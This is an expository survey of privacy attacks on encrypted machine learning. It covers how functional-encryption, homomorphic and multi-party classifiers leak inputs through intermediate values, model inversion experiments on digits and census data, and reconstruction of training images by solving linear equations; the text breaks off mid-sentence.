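# Attacks on Encrypted Machine Learning and Leakage from Privacy-Preserving Classifiers

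## Encrypted classification and what an attacker may see

Encrypted machine learning is a family of techniques for training or running a model on data that the computer doing the work should not be able to read. Hospitals, banks and phone owners often want predictions from a model on somebody else's machines, and an ordinary cloud service requires them to send the scan, account history or photograph in readable form. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this, and others have attacked those proposals. Some attacks break the underlying mathematics, but many instead work out the private data from information the system reveals in normal use.

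Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to classify a chest scan as healthy or diseased. The scan is a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel, the company's model is a function $f$, and the label is $f(x)$. The hospital wants the company to learn as little as possible about $x$. How much the company sees depends heavily on the system's design.

### Four designs for the same scan

Functional encryption (FE) lets the company read the answer and, in principle, nothing else. *Functional Encryption* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters) gave the formal definition. A trusted authority generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a master key, which the authority keeps. The authority can use the master key to derive a restricted key for a single function $f$. Whoever holds that restricted key can compute $f(x)$ from an encryption of $x$, but should learn nothing else about $x$. In the hospital's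 case, a health authority would hold the master key, inspect the company's model and issue the restricted key for it. The hospital would then encrypt the scan and send it to the company. *Illuminating the Dark* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) describes nearly this arrangement for a pharmaceutical firm that studies patient data. The arrangement is attractive because the authority acts only once per study and needs no servers for individual patients.

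Boneh and colleagues first state the security requirement as a game. An attacker collects restricted keys, chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and must identify which one was encrypted. The two messages must give the same output under every function for which the attacker holds a key, since otherwise the attacker could decrypt and compare. (They go on to show that this game is too weak for some functions, and propose a stricter definition.) This condition means that FE does not protect whatever $f(x)$ itself reveals. Carpov and colleagues note that a company could submit a network that outputs its input, which the authority would have to catch.

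The simplest FE schemes compute only a weighted sum, $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Panzade and Takabi (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of FE for machine learning, set out one of them. The master key is a list of secret numbers $s_i$. To encrypt a scan, the hospital picks a fresh random number $r$ and publishes $g^r$ together with $g^{r s_i + x_i}$ for each pixel, where $g$ is a public value. The restricted key for the weights $y_i$ is the single number $\sum_i y_i s_i$. The company raises each encrypted pixel to the power $y_i$ and multiplies the results, which gives

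$$g^{\,r\sum_i y_i s_i \,+\, \sum_i y_i x_i}.$$

The company can compute the first part from its key and $g^r$ and divide it out, which leaves $g^{\sum_i y_i x_i}$. It can then recover the sum if the sum is not too large. The individual pixels stay masked throughout.

When Carpov and colleagues wrote, practical schemes could compute at most quadratic functions (sums of products of two pixels), and a deep network is more complex than that. The company therefore evaluates several simple functions under encryption, receives their values unencrypted, and finishes the classification with an ordinary program. Because the company sees these intermediate values as well as the label, Carpov and colleagues distinguish the "minimal" leakage of the label from the "operational" leakage of everything visible.

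With homomorphic encryption (HE), the company computes on ciphertexts and the result is also a ciphertext, so it can't read the scan or the label. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would suit a hospital. A gateway inside the organisation generates keys for CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that is common in machine learning. The gateway keeps the secret key and gives the cloud company a public key and some auxiliary keys that let it rearrange the numbers inside a ciphertext. The company returns encrypted scores that only the gateway can decrypt.

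The obstacle to encrypted classification is computing time. CryptoNets, one of the first systems to run a neural network entirely on encrypted inputs, needed about 250 seconds to classify a handwritten digit on one processor core, although batching let it reach some 59,000 predictions an hour. One later system that Nguyen and colleagues review takes 56 seconds to run an image through ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. *PRICE* saves time by encrypting less. The gateway runs the deep part of the network itself, unencrypted, and the cloud computes only the last linear layer under encryption. Nguyen and colleagues reject the even faster option of sending the half-processed image unencrypted, because an attacker can use such intermediate values to reconstruct the input.

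The choice between FE and HE depends largely on who may read the result. Panzade and Takabi give the example of a hospital that outsources heart-disease prediction to a company and expects readable answers back. Under HE, the company needs an additional key to decrypt the results, while under FE the key it already has lets it read them. Carpov and colleagues add that if the company computes under HE and the health authority decrypts, the authority cannot tell which function the company computed, because HE alone provides no way to check.

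Secure multi-party computation (MPC) relies on keeping parties separate instead of on a secret key. The hospital splits every pixel into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two independently controlled servers. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with arithmetic modulo 256. To hide the number 5, its owner draws 201 at random and computes the other share as 60, since 201 + 60 = 261, which leaves 5 after subtracting 256. The servers can then compute $3x + 2$ without exchanging any messages. The first server triples its share and adds 2, which gives 93 modulo 256, and the second triples its share, which gives 180. The results add up to 273, which is 17 modulo 256, the correct answer.

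Other operations, such as multiplying two hidden values or testing whether a value is negative, require the servers to exchange numbers that they have first masked with randomness. In the system of Pentyala and colleagues, a trusted dealer prepares this randomness in advance, and each server returns its share of the prediction to the data owner, who alone adds the shares together. Neither server learns anything about the input beyond public facts such as its padded length, provided that the two servers do not pool their shares and the dealer colludes with neither. The system predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a protein in under 10 milliseconds on average. This is much faster than the HE figures above, but the team designed its small network around the protocol, and both servers know the network's weights.

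Instance encoding uses no cryptographic computation. The hospital transforms its training scans, by mixing each with other images or scrambling it, and gives the transformed scans to the company, which trains an ordinary network on them at ordinary speed. Some schemes use a secret. For example, *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026), an evaluation of disguised medical images, treats the transformation key as something the hospital must protect along with the scans. The company can see every encoded scan in full, so privacy depends on the assumption that nobody can undo the transformation.

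Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, proved that a useful encoding cannot guarantee privacy of cryptographic strength. Their theorem assumes that a learner trained on the encoded data reaches 51 percent accuracy and that the possible labelling rules are not trivial. Some attacker can then choose two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in a single example, with the same label in both, and tell from the encoded data which one the hospital used with probability $1/2 + \Omega(1/n)$. The attacker's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks no faster than $1/n$. This advantage may be tiny for a large archive, and telling two datasets apart reveals far less than seeing a scan, but sound encryption leaves an attacker with no usable advantage.

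### Where the private data comes out

In the attack by Carpov and colleagues, the attacker draws conclusions from the values that a functional encryption scheme is meant to release. They say that their work "does not attack the cryptographic security of functional encryption schemes". An attack on the cipher itself would refute the scheme's security claim by extracting the message or the key from ciphertexts that should have been useless to the attacker. Carpov and colleagues compare their work with leakage-abuse attacks on searchable encryption, which exploit what the scheme openly allows a server to observe. Designers can replace a broken cipher, but a stronger cipher does not help against values that the system publishes on purpose, so they have to publish fewer of them.

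A client's behaviour can also weaken security. *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) bases its security argument for a CKKS system on the user never sending back decrypted results. The paper argues that CKKS withstands an attacker who can obtain encryptions of chosen messages, and that an attacker who chooses ciphertexts would need to see those results. A hospital that decrypted the company's scores and returned them, perhaps to ask for a second opinion, would no longer meet that condition.

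Hardware can also leak information. A program that handles only ciphertexts still takes time, draws power and accesses memory in some order. If any of these varies with the secret data or the key, an attacker who can measure it learns something that the scheme's mathematical description leaves out.

### Attackers and their aims

Security claims assume a particular kind of attacker. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) give the two standard definitions in *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to infer private information from the messages and memory patterns it observes. A malicious attacker may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by tampering with messages, supplying false data or colluding with other corrupted parties. Protection against malicious attackers requires extra measures, such as proofs that each message is well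 formed, and De Viti and colleagues stress how much overhead these add. Probably for that reason, Carpov, Pentyala and their colleagues all assume honest-but-curious servers, so their guarantees do not cover a server that sends crafted messages.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as its behavior. *Secure-by-Disguise* distinguishes a weak adversary, who knows the disguising algorithm but not the key, from a strong one, who also has some leaked pairs of original and disguised images. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the features of medical images before sending them to a cloud server, assumes in its main setting that the server has no such pairs for training, and separately considers a server that has obtained the key. In FE, the company doesn't need leaked pairs, because it knows $f$ and can compute the values that any public scan would produce.

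Attackers also have different goals. Reconstruction means recovering an approximate or exact copy of the hidden scan. In attribute inference, the attacker predicts one property, such as the patient's sex, and may succeed without recovering an image. Distinguishing means deciding which of two candidate inputs lies behind the protected data, which can be harmful when the candidates are scans of two named patients. Because distinguishing requires so little, resisting it is a demanding standard, whereas Carlini and colleagues call resistance to reconstruction "arguably the weakest form of privacy that could be expected".

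Key recovery is the most damaging outcome in an HE system, since the secret key decrypts every scan the hospital has encrypted under it. Extraction of the model's weights instead harms the company, and the attacker may be a client who pays for predictions and uses them to copy the model.

### Running a model backwards

Many attacks on inputs descend from model inversion, which *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced. The paper attacks a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, weight, genetic markers and other data. The attacker knows the model, the patient's actual dose and some background information, and wants to infer a genetic marker. The attacker runs the model with each possible value of the marker, weights each value by how common it is and by how well the predicted dose matches the actual one, and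 picks the value with the highest weight. Accuracy reached up to 58 percent, against 36 percent without the model, and came within about 5 percentage points of a model trained directly to predict the marker.

Trying every possible value is infeasible for an image. The face pictures in the 2015 follow-up paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, had about 10,300 pixels each. Its attack uses the confidence scores that a face recogniser returns along with a name, and adjusts an image step by step to raise the chosen person's score. Crowd workers who saw the result for the simplest of three recognisers picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80 percent of the time on average. The image shows roughly what the model associates with a name. It does not reproduce a particular photograph that somebody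 submitted, whereas the hospital needs to protect a particular scan.

A learned inversion model tries to reconstruct the particular input. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) describes training a second neural network to act as the inverse of the first. The attacker gathers similar data, here chest scans from public collections, and computes the values $z = f(x)$ that the target system would reveal for each scan. The attacker then trains a network $g$ on the pairs $(z, x)$ so that $g(f(x))$ is as close as possible to $x$. Given the values observed for an unknown scan, $g$ estimates the scan. The attacker doesn't need the original training data of $f$. Carpov and colleagues remark that the attacker in FE is better placed than Fredrikson's, because the company already has the whole classifier and sees its intermediate values, while Fredrikson's attacker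 may have to query the classifier from outside.

An inverse $g$ cannot recover information that $f$ discards. If two scans give identical values, $g$ must return the same picture for both, and a network trained on squared error tends towards the average of all the scans that would produce those values. Chest scans resemble one another, so even that average may look convincing. We therefore can't tell how much a reconstruction reveals without comparing it with the best guess from the label alone.

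Experimenters usually score reconstructions with mean squared error (MSE) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). MSE is the average squared difference between original and reconstructed values, so a lower MSE means a closer copy. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. A common score for attribute inference is ROC AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and Fredrikson and colleagues reported up to 0.76 for the warfarin marker.

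## What the intermediate values of functional-encryption classifiers reveal

An inversion network needs an output of the target model. Functional encryption (FE) provides one by design, because the holder of a restricted key can read $f(x)$ in the clear. FE schemes fast enough for practical use cannot compute the class label itself, so they release several numbers from which the key holder works out the label. An attacker could do little with the label alone, but these numbers may reveal more about the input. Carpov and colleagues trained inversion networks on such numbers to measure how much they reveal about a handwritten digit or a census record.

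### An encrypted half and a clear half

An FE scheme has four algorithms, called Setup, KeyGen, Encrypt and Decrypt. In the pharmaceutical study that Carpov and colleagues imagine, the health authority runs Setup to create the public key and the master key, and KeyGen to derive the firm's restricted key. Doctors run Encrypt on their patients' data, and the firm runs Decrypt on its own servers to obtain $f(x)$. The authority sees neither the data nor the results, but patients must trust it not to collude with the firm and to refuse keys for functions that reveal too much. Carpov and colleagues write from the viewpoint of an authority that must decide whether a given network reveals too much.

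Cryptographers have designed FE schemes for arbitrary functions, but these remain mostly theoretical. The practical schemes compute either a linear function or a quadratic one:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad q(x)=\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where the weights $w_i$ or $Q_{ij}$ belong to the restricted key. Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues (2019), in *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, built a quadratic scheme from a pairing, a map that takes $g_1^a$ and $g_2^b$ to $g_T^{ab}$ and so multiplies two hidden numbers. For each pair of pixels, the ciphertext lets the server compute $g_T^{x_i x_j-\gamma s_i t_j}$. Here $s_i$ and $t_j$ come from the master key, and $\gamma$ is a random number that the sender draws afresh for each encryption. The server raises each of these values to the power $Q_{ij}$ and multiplies them all, which gives

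$$g_T^{\,q(x)-\gamma\, q(s,t)}, \qquad q(s,t)=\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}\,s_i t_j .$$

The restricted key is $g_2^{q(s,t)}$, and the ciphertext also contains $g_1^{\gamma}$. Pairing the two gives $g_T^{\gamma q(s,t)}$, which cancels the mask and leaves $g_T^{q(x)}$. The server can recover $q(x)$ from this if $q(x)$ is small.

Evaluating a quadratic function gives the server a decrypted result, so the server sees any value passed on to a second quadratic function. Choosing the largest of ten scores isn't a quadratic function, so even a classifier with no further layers reveals all ten scores when the user wanted only one label. Designers therefore split the classifier in two. The server evaluates $k$ functions $P_1(x),\dots,P_k(x)$ under encryption, with one restricted key for each, and does the rest in the clear.

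A general quadratic function of a 784-pixel image has more than 600,000 terms, which would take far too long. Ryffel and colleagues first reduce the image to 40 weighted sums $p_m\cdot x$, square them, and add up the squares with different weights for each output:

$$q_i(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{40} D_{im}\,(p_m\cdot x)^2 .$$

Encrypting an image with this shortcut took about 12 seconds, and evaluating it took about 3. Carpov and colleagues used the same form with 50 or 100 sums.

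The health authority could avoid releasing intermediate values by running the firm's whole network under homomorphic encryption and sending back a result that only the firm can decrypt. But it would then need substantial computing power for every patient.

### Ten equations and 784 unknowns

The two-part design comes from an earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Privacy Preserving Data Classification using Inner-product Functional Encryption* (Ligier, Carpov and colleagues, 2017). It classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The simplest version computed one weighted sum per digit under encryption, chose the digit with the largest sum, and misread 13.93 percent of the test images. Passing the same ten sums to an ensemble of decision trees lowered the error to 7.32 percent. The trees received only those sums, so the sums must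 contain information about the image that is lost by picking the largest. Splitting each digit into two or three subtypes, with a separate sum for each, lowered the error to 4.86 percent with 20 sums and 4.36 percent with 30. These further gains required releasing more numbers, each of which took about 2.3 seconds to decrypt.

Ligier and colleagues saw that an attacker might use the sums too. Each sum gives one linear equation in the unknown pixels. With 784 independent equations, the attacker could solve for the exact image. With fewer, recovery depends on how many inputs are plausible. In their small example, the secret is a list of sixteen zeros and ones, and the attacker knows four sums with random weights between 0 and 99. Infinitely many lists of whole numbers satisfy the four equations, but only one consists of zeros and ones. A brute-force search of the 65,536 possible lists found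 it in a few seconds, even though the encryption was sound.

Nobody can search all $256^{784}$ possible images in this way. Ligier and colleagues also looked for evidence that the sums conceal handwriting. They used optimisation software to find the image closest to a thick 4 that produces exactly the same sums as a thin 4. The result still looked much like the thick 4, and the reverse experiment also worked. If every digit had a double with a different shape but identical sums, the server could not tell which of the two a person had written. They conceded that this ideal property may fail in practice, but thought that finding an image really close to the original from its sums "seems to be hard".

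That judgement gave too little weight to what an attacker knows beforehand. Ten linear equations in 784 unknowns leave at least 774 directions in which the image can vary, so different images can produce the same ten values. But almost none of the pixel grids that satisfy the equations look like handwriting, and an attacker with thousands of sample digits can favour the ones that do. Later that year, the group published a separate leakage study, *Information Leakage Analysis of Inner-Product Functional Encryption Based Data Classification*. In *Illuminating the Dark*, they then trained a neural network on examples to learn which images are plausible.

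### Estimating the leakage

Carpov and colleagues define the information leakage of a function $f$ as the most that anyone could infer about $x$ from $f(x)$ and a full description of $f$. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, but an output of $n$ bits reveals at most $n$ bits about the input. So if the input is a long string of random bits and the output is short, most of the input stays hidden.

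The ceiling gives much weaker assurance for digits. A raw MNIST image takes up 6,272 bits. The sums in the 2017 system fell in a range of about 1.36 million whole numbers, so each could reveal at most about 20 bits, and ten of them about 200. However, 17 bits are enough to give each of the 70,000 images in MNIST its own number, so even a single sum could in principle single out an image from that list. The ceiling should therefore be compared with the number of bits needed to describe the inputs that actually occur, which information theorists call their entropy. Carpov and colleagues point out that classifiers typically work on low-entropy data and are meant to extract the few most informative bits from it.

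The team distinguishes minimal leakage (from the label alone) from operational leakage (here from the label together with $P_1(x),\dots,P_k(x)$). To estimate both, they trained two inversion networks for each digit classifier. One received only the predicted label, and the other received the label and the $k$ values. Both had two hidden layers of 256 units and output all 784 pixels. The team initialized the label-only network to output the average training image for the given digit. The gap between the two networks' errors shows how much the $k$ values add to the leakage.

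The result for the second network is a lower bound on operational leakage. No learning algorithm is the best predictor for every problem, so an attacker with a better network or more data may recover more. The comparison also assumes that the networks extract information equally well in both cases, which Carpov and colleagues say they cannot prove. The released values may therefore still not be harmless, even if a network predicts no better from them than from the label alone.

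The team ran these experiments without encryption, since a correct FE scheme would return exactly the same $P_i(x)$. They trained the classifier and the inversion networks on the same images and measured the errors on a separate test set. The simulated attacker therefore had samples from the same population as the images it tried to reconstruct. A real attacker might have less representative data; for example, a firm that studies patients in one country might only have records from another.

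### Handwritten digits

Carpov and colleagues varied the number of released values from 1 to 10, using linear and quadratic first layers. Some classifiers processed these values in the clear with a hidden layer of 256 units, while others used them directly in a simple logistic model. Including the census experiments, there were 66 classifiers.

Given a single released value, the digit classifier was right about half the time if the value was linear and more than 70 percent of the time if it was quadratic, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With that value, the inversion network had about the same error as the network given only the label, so by this estimate one FE evaluation leaks about as much as the label does.

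With five values, the label-only network's mean squared error was between 1.11 and 1.5 times that of the network given the values, depending on the digit. The label-only network produces roughly the average image of each digit, so its error equals the natural variation among images of that digit. The five values therefore accounted for between 10 and 33 percent of this variation. Digits such as 1 were easier to recover than digits such as 8, even though the restricted keys were the same.

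With ten values, Carpov and colleagues judged the reconstructions "quite good" and could make out individual writing styles. They printed the best and worst reconstructions of each digit next to the originals. The two were identical when reconstructed from the label alone, as one would expect from an average, but with ten values the reconstructions varied between writers.

Linear and quadratic classifiers did not differ significantly in how much they leaked, although the linear ones leaked slightly more when they released many values. The team had expected quadratic functions to protect privacy better, since more of the computation happens under encryption. The number of released values mattered more than the kind of function. More accurate classifiers also tended to leak more. The correlation between accuracy and the inversion network's error was about −0.8 for quadratic classifiers and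 −0.87 for linear ones.

Revealing fewer intermediate values may be a partial remedy. An earlier quadratic classifier, with one key per digit and no unencrypted layers after the encrypted one, had reached 97.54 percent accuracy with ten keys. Carpov and colleagues found that a quadratic classifier with an unencrypted hidden layer did about as well with five values as the simpler logistic version did with ten. With five values, the firm does half the decryption work and sees half as many numbers.

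How serious the result is depends on what counts as harm. The summary of the 2018 version, *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2018), called the leakage "a major security flaw" of FE-based classifiers and warned that somebody who knows a person's handwriting could impersonate them. The published version describes "some operational weaknesses" that better schemes could mitigate. This milder wording fits the evidence better, because the team did not test whether a person or a program could match a reconstructed digit to its writer. They also noted that an image-similarity score such as SSIM would suit the digits better than mean squared error.

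### Census records

The second dataset, Census Income, describes about 50,000 people by attributes such as age, education and race. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After encoding, each record consisted of 82 numbers, 77 of them yes-or-no entries. Here the attacker tried to infer one entry at a time, such as whether the person is male. Carpov and colleagues scored the guesses by ROC AUC.

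The network given the released values beat the network given only the predicted income class on all five attributes tested, even when it received just one value. The network given only the class still had a ROC AUC above 0.5 on every attribute. Carpov and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's uneven make-up, but a predictor with no information has an expected ROC AUC of 0.5 however rare the attribute is. Their other explanation, that income correlates with sex and race, is therefore more likely. The income class alone reveals something about both, and no encryption scheme can prevent that if the firm is supposed to learn the income class.

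Leakage of a person's sex grew with the number of released values. Carpov and colleagues write that with six to ten values, an attacker can say with very high confidence that a given person is male, and they call such a deployment a real risk to privacy. The base rates put this in perspective. In this dataset 66.92 percent of people are men, so someone who always answers "male" is right two times out of three. For race the proportions are more lopsided:

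| Attribute | Share of records |
|---|---|
| White | 86.39% |
| Black | 9.59% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.19% |
| Other | 0.83% |

The smallest group has only about 400 people, and only a fraction of them were in the test set. Carpov and colleagues advise caution about the results for the two rarest groups. An attacker might also correctly rank people by how likely they are to belong to a small group and still be wrong about most of those it identifies as members.

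The census results give the health authority a clearer rule than the digit results do. Releasing more values barely improved the income predictions but steadily revealed more about people's sex. A firm that asked for ten keys to predict a yes-or-no answer would gain little from most of them, so the authority could reasonably refuse the request.

### Training the network to hide the font

Ryffel and colleagues knew the 2018 version of this work but studied a different goal for the attacker. They argued that attackers often want a particular fact about an input rather than the whole input. For example, the operator of a mail server that filters spam might want to know which topics interest the recipient. They therefore asked whether an attacker could distinguish between two inputs that have the same public label but different private ones.

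Ryffel and colleagues tested whether a digit classifier's intermediate values also reveal the font. They generated 60,000 distorted images of digits in two fonts, with the digit as the public label and the font as the private one. The attacker trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, to predict the font from the ten values the digit classifier released. In fewer than ten passes through the data, the network reached 93.5 percent accuracy, and 96.9 percent when all the images showed the same digit. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The researchers had not designed the digit classifier to record the font, and they call this side effect collateral learning.

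Releasing fewer values helped here too. With four values the attacker's accuracy dropped to 76.4 percent on average. With three, the classifier still read 97.1 percent of the digits correctly, two points below its best. The team then added adversarial training, in which the encrypted layers learn to serve the digit classifier and to frustrate a simulated attacker at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\big[E_{\text{digit}}(\theta)-\alpha\,E_{\text{font}}(\theta)\big].$$

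Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the encrypted layers. $E_{\text{digit}}(\theta)$ is the lowest error a digit classifier can reach from their output, and $E_{\text{font}}(\theta)$ is the lowest error the simulated attacker can reach. The factor $\alpha$, which the team set to 1.7, determines how much the attacker's error counts. After 50 rounds of this training, the team froze the encrypted layers and trained a new attacker on their output for another 50 rounds.

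The defence hid the font well. When the digit was fixed, ten standard learning methods guessed the font with 52.5 to 58.9 percent accuracy, while the system's own accuracy stayed above 97.7 percent. Random forests and nearest-neighbour methods did somewhat better than neural networks, probably because the simulated attacker in training was a neural network. Even a small advantage can matter if the same person sends many images. If errors on different images were independent, an attacker with 58.9 percent accuracy could identify the font more than 95 percent of the time by taking a majority vote over a hundred digits.

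A more basic limit is that the designer has to name the private feature in advance. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledge this and call protecting all features other than the public label an open problem. In the published version of their paper, Carpov and colleagues also point out that a network that hides the font may still reveal slant, stroke width or position. They say that their reconstruction method would apply "quite efficiently" to the scheme because the scheme uses a large number of keys.

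They give no experiment to support this, and their argument is stronger against the original design with ten values than against the defended one, which works best with three to five. In their tests, five values accounted for at most a third of the variation within any digit. Reconstruction from a defended network would probably produce a better image than the average digit, but it might well be worse than the pictures Carpov and colleagues obtained from ten values.

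### A spam filter with twenty outputs

Ryffel and colleagues had spam filtering in mind as one use of their design, and Wang, Karunanayake and colleagues (2020) built a filter based on it in *Privacy-Preserving Spam Filtering using Functional Encryption*. The sender's program counts how often each of 2,000 to 5,000 selected words occurs in an email and encrypts the counts under the recipient's public key. The recipient has given the mail server a restricted key, so the server can sort out spam while the recipient is offline. It decrypts 20 values per email and passes them to a small network in the clear.

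The filter was more than 96 percent accurate on three public collections of email, but it was slow. With 2,000 words, decrypting the values took about 26 seconds per email. The server spent nearly 17 of those seconds on the last step of decryption, recovering the 20 numbers from their exponents.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 20 values reveal what an email says. They chose the ten words from one collection that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail and labelled each email by whether it contained one of them. A network given only the 20 values predicted this label with over 90 percent accuracy. They concluded that a mail server could detect whether particular words occur in an encrypted message.

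The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much the intermediate values help an attacker. Wang and colleagues don't report how common the words were. If a word occurs in 8 percent of emails, an attacker who always answers "absent" is right 92 percent of the time. They also chose words that separate spam from legitimate mail, and the spam verdict, which the server is meant to learn, already helps to predict those words. A comparison with an attacker who sees only the verdict, as Carpov and colleagues did, would have shown how much the values add. So would a test on words unrelated to spam, such as the name of an illness.

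There is still good reason to suspect the design, because the filter outputs 20 numbers for a yes-or-no question, twice the maximum that Carpov and colleagues released for a digit. Fewer outputs would also have made decryption faster. Wang and colleagues suggest the adversarial training of Ryffel and colleagues as a remedy but leave it for future work.

### Keeping the intermediate values encrypted

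Security proofs for the cipher do not cover this kind of leakage. Panzade and Takabi compared five FE classifiers by whether the underlying scheme withstands chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker can have messages of its choice encrypted. All five had such a guarantee, including the classifiers from which Carpov and colleagues reconstructed digits. Panzade and Takabi urge designers to consider leakage as well as the security of the cipher.

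*Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) removes the clear intermediate values. An ordinary restricted key for the first layer $f_1$ lets the server read $f_1(x)$. This protocol instead issues a key for $f_1$ followed by encryption, so the server obtains an encryption of $f_1(x)$ and can apply the key for the next layer to it. The combination of $f_1$ and the encryption step must still be a quadratic function, so the team designed a scheme whose encryption step is linear.

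Building encryption into a key has a drawback. It makes the encryption deterministic, and identical inputs would then lead to identical ciphertexts. Hong and colleagues restore the randomness with secret linear functions. A trusted key distributor draws an invertible scrambling function $\gamma$ for the input, and further functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the layers in between. The client encrypts $\gamma(x)$. For a network of three layers, the distributor then issues keys for

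$$\mathrm{Enc}\circ h_1\circ f_1\circ\gamma^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{Enc}\circ h_2\circ f_2\circ h_1^{-1},\qquad f_3\circ h_2^{-1}.$$

Each key undoes the previous scrambling, applies its layer, scrambles the result again and encrypts it. The last key skips the scrambling and encryption, so the server reads only $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$.

Hong and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure against a malicious server, even if the server colludes with other clients. The proof assumes that the key distributor is honest and the two underlying encryption schemes are secure. This guarantee is stronger than security against an honest-but-curious server, which is the kind of server that Carpov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assumed.

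The price is very long running times. The team tested networks with a single hidden layer of four units on two small datasets:

| Dataset | Numbers per input | Key generation | Evaluation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 1.05 hours | 1.11 hours | 0.93 seconds |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 3.61 hours | 3.32 hours | 1.13 seconds |

These times are for one input. Ryffel and colleagues evaluated a 784-pixel image in 3 seconds, with the intermediate values unencrypted. According to Hong and colleagues' formula, the work of generating keys grows with the square of the number of input values. If the hidden layer stayed the same size, generating keys for an MNIST image would therefore take several thousand times as much work as for a breast-cancer record.

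The secret scrambling functions also differ between clients, so the distributor has to generate new keys for each one. In the pharmaceutical study, the health authority would again have to do hours of computing for every patient, which FE was supposed to avoid. The client still does very little work, since encryption takes about a second.

Even this protocol leaks a little more than the label. Its layers can compute only polynomials, so it cannot pick the largest score under encryption. The server therefore sees a score for each class, three when classifying an iris and two when classifying a tumour.

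## Recovering inputs from networks trained under functional encryption

The designers of the digit and spam classifiers trained their networks on unencrypted data. A hospital may want to outsource the training as well, which puts its whole archive at risk. In *CryptoNN*, Xu, Joshi and Li (2019) proposed using functional encryption (FE) to protect data during outsourced training. Their example was a group of clinics that want a diagnostic model for X-ray and MRI images but lack the computers and experts to train one. They decided against homomorphic encryption because it hides the predictions from the server, which then cannot compare them with the correct labels to adjust the network.

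### CryptoNN and FENet

In CryptoNN, a trusted authority holds the master key, and the clinics encrypt their images and labels under a common public key. The server trains a neural network on the ciphertexts. If an image has $n$ pixels and the first layer has $m$ neurons, each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of the pixels. Together these sums are

$$Z = WX,$$

where $X$ is the list of pixels and $W$ is a table of weights with one row per neuron. At every training step, the server sends its current weights to the authority, receives a restricted key for each row, and decrypts $Z$. From then on it works with ordinary numbers. It runs the remaining layers, measures the error at the output and adjusts the weights.

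CryptoNN also encrypts the labels, with a scheme that lets the server read the difference between its prediction and the correct label. Xu and colleagues saw that the server can work out the label from this difference, since it knows its own prediction, and they advised clinics to replace the labels with random codes. They did not extend this reasoning to the images, and wrote that "the inner-product result" (one of the weighted sums) "cannot be used to directly infer the factor". This is true of a single sum over many pixels, but the server decrypts $m$ sums for every image.

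They conceded that the first layer's output might allow some inference, so they assumed that the server would not gather readable images resembling the encrypted ones. This assumption rules out the inversion networks of Carpov and colleagues, which learn from such images.

*FENet* (Panzade and Takabi, 2023) keeps the same basic structure. It has one version with ordinary FE and another with function-hiding encryption, in which a restricted key conceals the weights associated with it. But the server has to know the weights anyway, because it trains the network. *Poster* (Panzade) describes an early version of the system, in which the encrypted first layer takes the weights as readable input under either kind of encryption. That version trained much faster than CryptoNN. The figures below are for two passes through the MNIST digits.

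| System | Encryption of the images | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNN's network, unprotected | None | 4 hours | 95.48% |
| CryptoNN | Ordinary FE | 57 hours | 95.49% |
| Early FENet | Ordinary FE | 2 hours | 93.14% |
| Early FENet | Function-hiding FE | 26 hours | 92.97% |

Some of the speed-up may come from the software, since CryptoNN used a Python toolkit for its cryptography and FENet used a library written in C.

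FENet's designers knew that the readable sums might be a problem. In the survey *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Using Functional Encryption*, Panzade, Takabi and Cai (2023) warned that a server could try to retrieve information from decrypted values and suggested that security researchers study inversion attacks on such systems.

### Three pixels, three equations

*Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) demonstrates an attack that needs no sample images. The server has the weights $W$ and the sums $Z$, so the pixels $X$ are the only unknowns in the linear system $Z = WX$.

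Take an image of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 and 10, and a first layer of three neurons. Suppose the server decrypts the sums 13, 29 and 16:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1+x_2+x_3&=13\\
x_1+2x_2+3x_3&=29\\
2x_1+x_2+x_3&=16
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives $x_1 = 3$. The other two then reduce to $x_2+x_3=10$ and $2x_2+3x_3=26$, so $x_2=4$ and $x_3=6$, and the server has the exact image. The same procedure, Gaussian elimination, works for any number of pixels as long as there are at least as many independent equations as unknowns. An equation is independent if it does not follow from the others, and rows of randomly chosen weights are practically always independent.

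Now suppose that the network has only two neurons, and the server never sees the sum 16. The two remaining equations have infinitely many solutions, all of the form

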